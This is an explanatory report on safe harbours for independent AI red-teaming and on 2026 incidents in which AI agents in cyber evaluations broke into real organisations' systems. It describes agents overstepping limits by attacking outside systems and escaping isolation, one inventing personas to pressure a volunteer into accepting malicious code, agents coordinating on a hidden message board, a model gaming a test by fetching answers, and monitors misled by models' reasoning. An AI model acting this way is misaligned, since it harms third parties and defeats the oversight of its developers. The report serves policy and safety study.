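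The proposed legal safe harbour is a draft commitment that a company could copy. The company would treat good-faith research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), make no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If somebody else sued the tester, the company would state publicly that the tester had acted in good faith. The commitment would cover tests for every kind of behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, including bias and hate speech as well as security flaws.

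Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for such research. It could not restrict a project because the results might embarrass it. It would offer an access programme in which independent reviewers judged proposals promptly. It would also let suspended users appeal and restore the accounts of researchers it had wrongly suspended.

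Neither promise gives testers deeper access. They would still have only the prompts and settings available to other customers, and the company could keep its filters on. The proposal protects black-box testing of released models, so it would not help testers who need activations, a helpful-only model or access before release.

In return, the tester would have to:

- test only the systems that the company's policy covers;
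- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would be illegal;
- avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or invading anyone's privacy;
- stop at once if she comes across other people's private data, report it and delete her copies.

Under these rules, the researcher could have appealed her suspension instead of opening a second account. She would have reported the jailbreak, waited about three months and then published.

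The duty to delete private data could make some findings hard to check. If a model outputs someone's medical record, the text is the best evidence that the leak happened. Once a tester deletes it, the only remaining evidence is her own account and whatever logs the company chooses to keep. She could ask the company to confirm in writing what it received before she deletes her copy, though the proposed duties don't include this step.

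### What companies have promised so far

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason when they enforced their policies. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

Several of the companies already had legal safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as flaws that let someone break into another user's account, so a tester who got a chatbot to write hate speech might not be protected. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith.

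OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, which shows that a company can change its terms quickly when researchers give it suitable wording. Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous, and the word "academic" might exclude journalists or artists.

A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that company policies often discouraged it.

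OpenAI now invites people acting in good faith to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" through its bug bounty programme, which has detailed rules on a separate page. The invitation itself does not guarantee that the company will leave a tester's account alone. Before starting a scan, a tester should check whether the rules cover the behaviour she wants to test, whether they protect her from suspension as well as lawsuits, and who decides whether she has complied. She should also save a dated copy of the rules, because a company can change them during her test.

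### Reporting a flaw that affects many models

The 2024 proposal assumes that a tester reports a flaw to one company, but a jailbreak may work on models from several. If it works on models from five companies and the tester tells only one before publishing after 90 days, she may expose the other four companies' customers before those companies know about the flaw. If she reports it to all five, she has to deal with five sets of rules, and one company may ask for more time after the other four have fixed the problem.

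*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and many of the same colleagues, makes three proposals to address this problem. Testers would use a standard form to report AI flaws. Developers would set up disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and would protect the people who use those programmes. A coordination centre would pass reports on to every company affected, much as coordinators in computer security have for decades contacted the makers of all the products that share a flaw.

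AI flaws are harder to handle under this system than software bugs. A programmer can usually reproduce a bug exactly and confirm that a repair has removed it. A jailbreak often works only some of the time, and a company may reduce its success rate without eliminating it. The tester and the company therefore have to agree on what counts as fixed, or the tester may publish a flaw that the company believes it has fixed.

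A coordination centre would have disadvantages as well. It would hold a collection of working attacks, so it would need strong security. It would also have to decide which companies, including small firms that host open-weight models, it trusts with each report.

To make the legal promise easier to adopt, HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026, a standard statement that organisations can use to authorise testing of their AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* also includes an older statement for ordinary security research. An organisation that adopts either statement agrees to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it.

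According to CyberScoop, the new framework covers AI safety and unintended behaviour that can affect security, so it partly closes the gap in the Justice Department's policy. Testers would also have less to read if many companies used the same text.

HackerOne has a commercial interest here because it runs disclosure programmes for the organisations it wants to adopt the statement. This doesn't make the wording less useful to testers. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* says the Justice Department recommends such statements in its guidance on disclosure programmes. However, the framework protects testers only at organisations that have adopted it. A promise not to sue is also only the legal half of what Longpre and colleagues proposed.

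### Attackers who claim to be researchers

Companies have good reason to worry that criminals will claim to be testers, because a researcher who sends 20,000 forbidden prompts looks to them much like an attacker. If every suspended user could get reinstated by claiming to do research, suspensions would not protect anyone.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection should depend on what a tester did, judged afterwards. A criminal who used a jailbreak to write malware and then sold it has not reported the flaw, kept it confidential or avoided harm, so he would not qualify even if he had a university email address. They argue that the safe harbour gives criminals no new freedom because it protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules.

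This is convincing for the legal safe harbour, since a court case always comes after the event, but less so for the technical one. If a company leaves a suspicious account open for a week while it investigates, an attacker has another week to use the model. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell researchers from attackers without placing a heavy burden on the developer, and suggest two ways to do it.

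The first is to review testers in advance. Universities, non-profits or a public body such as the US National AI Research Resource would approve researchers and give them access through the institution's own API keys. The company could trace each prompt to an institution, which would be responsible for any misuse. Meta has used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

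Advance review works best for people who belong to an institution, so the artist who tested Midjourney might not have qualified. A company could also weaken the system by accepting only a few friendly partners, which is why Longpre and colleagues want the public body to help choose the partners.

The second way is to review suspensions afterwards. Any suspended user can appeal, but the results depend on how accurately the reviewers identify real researchers. Suppose 1,000 suspended users appeal, of whom 50 are real researchers. If the reviewers recognise 90 per cent of the researchers and wrongly accept 2 per cent of the others, they will restore 45 researchers and 19 other users, so about 30 per cent of the restored accounts will belong to people who should have stayed suspended.

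The company can reduce the harm from such mistakes by keeping its filters on and monitoring the restored accounts. It could also ask testers to register a short plan and the time of the scan beforehand. An attacker could register too, but the record would make them easier to trace. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, advance approval is safer than judging the testing afterwards, because the company can't take back an answer the model has already given.

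### Who the promise binds and what "good faith" means

A developer's promise not to sue testers doesn't stop others from suing them. If the chatbot a researcher is testing runs on a cloud company's servers, she may also need that company's permission. In its comments to the Copyright Office, HackerOne described a situation in which a developer welcomes tests but a business that runs its own copy of the system does not. The developer's promise also doesn't protect a tester whose scan damages someone else's website or computer.

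A company's safe harbour promise doesn't bind prosecutors, but it can make unauthorised access harder to prove, because the company has publicly authorised that access. It doesn't help with crimes that don't depend on the company's permission, such as making illegal images. Only a government can protect testers from prosecution for those, which is a good reason to have laws as well as company promises. Companies still have little reason to wait for such laws, since they control the two risks that testers meet most often, suspension and claims for breach of contract.

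The vagueness of "good faith" matters most when the company decides what it means. A developer that has just read an embarrassing report is a poor judge of the tester's motives, yet the clauses that Longpre and colleagues found at Meta and Anthropic in 2024 gave the developer the final decision. Longpre and colleagues consider removing that power the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. A court or an independent reviewer would then decide whether the tester acted in good faith.

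Specific duties also make "good faith" less vague. A reviewer can check when a researcher reported a jailbreak, which systems she tested and whether she published early, but it is hard to establish whether she meant well. Fixed rules can still be too strict if they leave out intent. In August 2026, Latvia's government was consulting on draft rules for security researchers that made protection depend partly on the effects of a test. *Policy Pulse* argued that protection should also depend on the researcher's intent, so that a bad effect would count against her only until she showed that she had acted properly. It contrasted the draft with a model clause, from a guide by five agencies, that protects anyone who makes a "good-faith effort to comply".

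The model clause suits AI testing better because a tester can seldom predict everything a model will do. Suppose the researcher asks a chatbot about its privacy rules and it unexpectedly prints another customer's address. Under a rule based only on effects, she could lose her protection as soon as the address appeared, and would have a reason to say nothing. If protection also depends on her conduct, she can keep it by stopping the test and reporting the leak.

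## When a safety test harms outside systems

A developer's safe harbour protects testers only from that developer's own legal claims. This limit mattered little when testers mostly sent prompts to chatbots, because any malware a chatbot wrote stayed in a log until somebody ran it. An agent can run the code it writes, open accounts, send messages and use passwords it finds. If the test network is connected to the internet, these actions can affect companies that don't know about the test.

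Cyber tests carry the most risk because testers tell the agent to attack something and often switch off its filters to measure what it can do. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into outsiders' systems during such tests.

### Tests in outside evaluators' networks

Irregular builds practice networks for AI developers' cyber tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models reached the real systems of three organisations while using these networks, in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that the network was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open without either knowing. In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model reached a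 database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful code that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real computers.

Other developers' models escaped their test environments in the same way. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. Meta said that its model exploited a weakness in a third-party service, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May.

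Irregular has not said how many incidents there were. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the company's argument that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from one evaluation scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that a shared cause doesn't make them a single incident. He is right from the victims' perspective, since each organisation suffered its own intrusion and may have its own claim.

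The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it wanted them to work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, including the freedom to download tools. It ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models and the developers' cyber filters off. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it had to help GitHub, which hosts the project, clear up what the agents left behind.

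AISI intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but it hadn't told them which online actions were forbidden, and nothing stopped them in time. No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox, the isolated machine the agents worked on.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The gap probably reflects a real difference between the models, but the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

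### OpenAI's own test

OpenAI itself ran the test that reached Hugging Face, with no outside evaluator involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that models in its internal cyber evaluations, mainly an unreleased research model, got past controls meant to isolate them and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face and to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. At Irregular, by contrast, the way out had been open by mistake.

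According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI also had a warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, made repairs and restarted the tests. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

The outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research did not cover why nobody stopped the test in June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so readers depend on OpenAI's own account of that earlier decision.

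### Faulty networks or faulty models

In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they had no internet access. After a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of that explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning. It now thinks the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and were willing to do harm to finish the task.

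Some of the evidence comes from restarting the models at points in the original transcripts. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the signs were unambiguous. Another model had stopped its attack during the original test, which Anthropic first took as a hopeful sign, but it continued in most of the reruns.

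Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases and that the incidents were not a sign of misbehaviour, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). But three cases are weak evidence that Gemini would usually stop, and it had already entered the companies' systems before it did.

### Who is liable

Only the owner of a computer, or someone acting for the owner, can authorise a test of it. A contract between a developer and an evaluator binds only those two, so it does not reduce the rights of a company whose database an agent copied during a test.

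Criminal charges over an accident would be hard to prove. The main unauthorised-access offences in American and British law require intent, and a tester who thought the network was sealed didn't intend to enter a stranger's computer. That defence is weaker for someone who leaves a test running after learning that the agent has reached outside systems.

A civil negligence claim doesn't require intent. The injured company would have to show that the tester owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused its loss. *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (Robinson, 2026) describes isolated networks and continuous monitoring as recognised good practice but not yet a settled legal standard for AI evaluations. The rules that evaluators have published since the incidents will probably help to create one. An evaluator that ignores those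 rules will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

Irregular's contracts with its clients are not public, so it is unknown how they divided responsibility. Suppose an agent causes a hospital $2 million of damage, and the contract caps the evaluator's liability to the developer at $500,000. The hospital can still claim the full $2 million from the evaluator if the evaluator was at fault. The contract matters later, when the evaluator tries to recover money from the developer. A small non-profit could go bankrupt before then, so it needs insurance or a developer's promise to cover such claims before it starts the test.

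The injured company also needs evidence, most of which may be in the tester's logs. Robinson points out that once a lawsuit is reasonably likely, American courts can penalise a party that failed to take reasonable steps to keep relevant records. The heaviest penalties, however, require proof that the party meant to deprive the other side of those records.

In August, The Record reported that it was unclear whether police or regulators had opened investigations into the cases at Irregular. California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and the state's lawsuit doesn't settle what OpenAI may owe the organisations whose systems its agents entered.

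A federal executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, and Robinson notes that federal policy on private test environments remains voluntary.

### Finding out and telling the owners

A company can't sue, or even change its passwords, until it knows what happened. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions.

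| Test | When the agents acted | How it came to light | When the owners learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular, first three incidents | From April | Anthropic's review on 23 and 24 July | From 27 July |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular, fourth incident | January | Anthropic's further review in August | August or later |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Unclear | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | By 4 August |
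| Gemini at Irregular | May | Irregular told the developers in late July | Unclear |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | 25 to 28 July | AISI's security alert on 28 July | GitHub before 4 August; others unclear |
| OpenAI's models in its own test | July | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and learned the source from OpenAI after 20 July |

Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact, which made incidents this rare easy to miss. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six bad runs among the 141,006. The July review also missed a set of transcripts, so the fourth incident came to light later. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests and training, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

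The public learned about the Gemini incidents only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. Google said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes a Google executive saying that the company made sure the three organisations knew. Notifying them lets them protect themselves, but other evaluators can't learn from the fault unless they hear about it too.

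### The halt and the new rules

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It soon restarted the internal ones, but kept outside testers from running cyber tests on its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters. By 31 August it had let them resume. The halt applied to every outside evaluator, including those whose networks had worked properly.

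Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of any organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Run the test in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and check this before every evaluation.
- Under close supervision, have the model try to escape before the real test starts.
- Make sure that the task has a solution.
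- State what the agent may and may not touch, as an order ("You should not access the internet") rather than a description ("You do not have internet access").
- Watch the run live, and end it if the agent goes out of bounds.

Good evidence supports the third rule. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the hidden message board they used to coordinate. AISI also found that faulty prompts had led some agents to think they could succeed only by going out of bounds. However, other agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed, so making tasks solvable reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

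How well monitoring works depends on what the monitor examines. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. But a separate set of monitors, which review a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also relied on the model's claims that everything was simulated. Network monitoring is less vulnerable to such claims. AISI discovered its incident when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test machine.

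AISI is adding live monitoring and finer control over which sites an agent can reach, and its staff must now justify giving an agent internet access. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, when to stop them and whom to notify. Irregular paused its evaluations for OpenAI and is preparing a white paper on containment.

### What a sealed test can't measure

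Sealing the network makes a test less like a real attack. A human attacker can look up a manual or download a program halfway through, but an agent that can't may fail for lack of a tool. Testers can put copies of common tools inside the sandbox, but they have to guess which ones the agent will need. If they leave one out, an agent with a dangerous ability may still get a low score.

Internet access can also make a model look more capable than it is. Frontier Security, an American testing company, gave Kimi K3 access to a short list of sites for downloading software. The list included GitHub, and Robinson reports that the model fetched the answers from there instead of solving the task. This harmed nobody's systems, but the score no longer measured hacking ability.

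Stop rules are more likely to end long tests by mistake than short ones. Suppose a monitor wrongly halts an agent once in every 10,000 actions. The chance of a false stop is 5 per cent in a run of 500 actions and 63 per cent in a run of 10,000. The agents in Anthropic's incidents worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours each, so a monitor that rarely interrupts a short exercise could wrongly end many of the hardest ones. Pausing the run while a person checks the alarm would save more of them, but someone has to be on duty.

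Testing whether a model respects limits is harder than testing how well it can hack, because the model may act differently when it recognises a simulation. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. Before taking such action, the newer models always said, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test does not establish what they would do to a real company.

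For tests that need the internet, Anthropic now decides case by case, based on whether it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its permitted scope. Some companies might also agree to let agents attack their real systems, as many already let human security testers do. Their consent would give testers a realistic target that they could lawfully attack, but it wouldn't cover suppliers or customers whose systems the agent reached through theirs.
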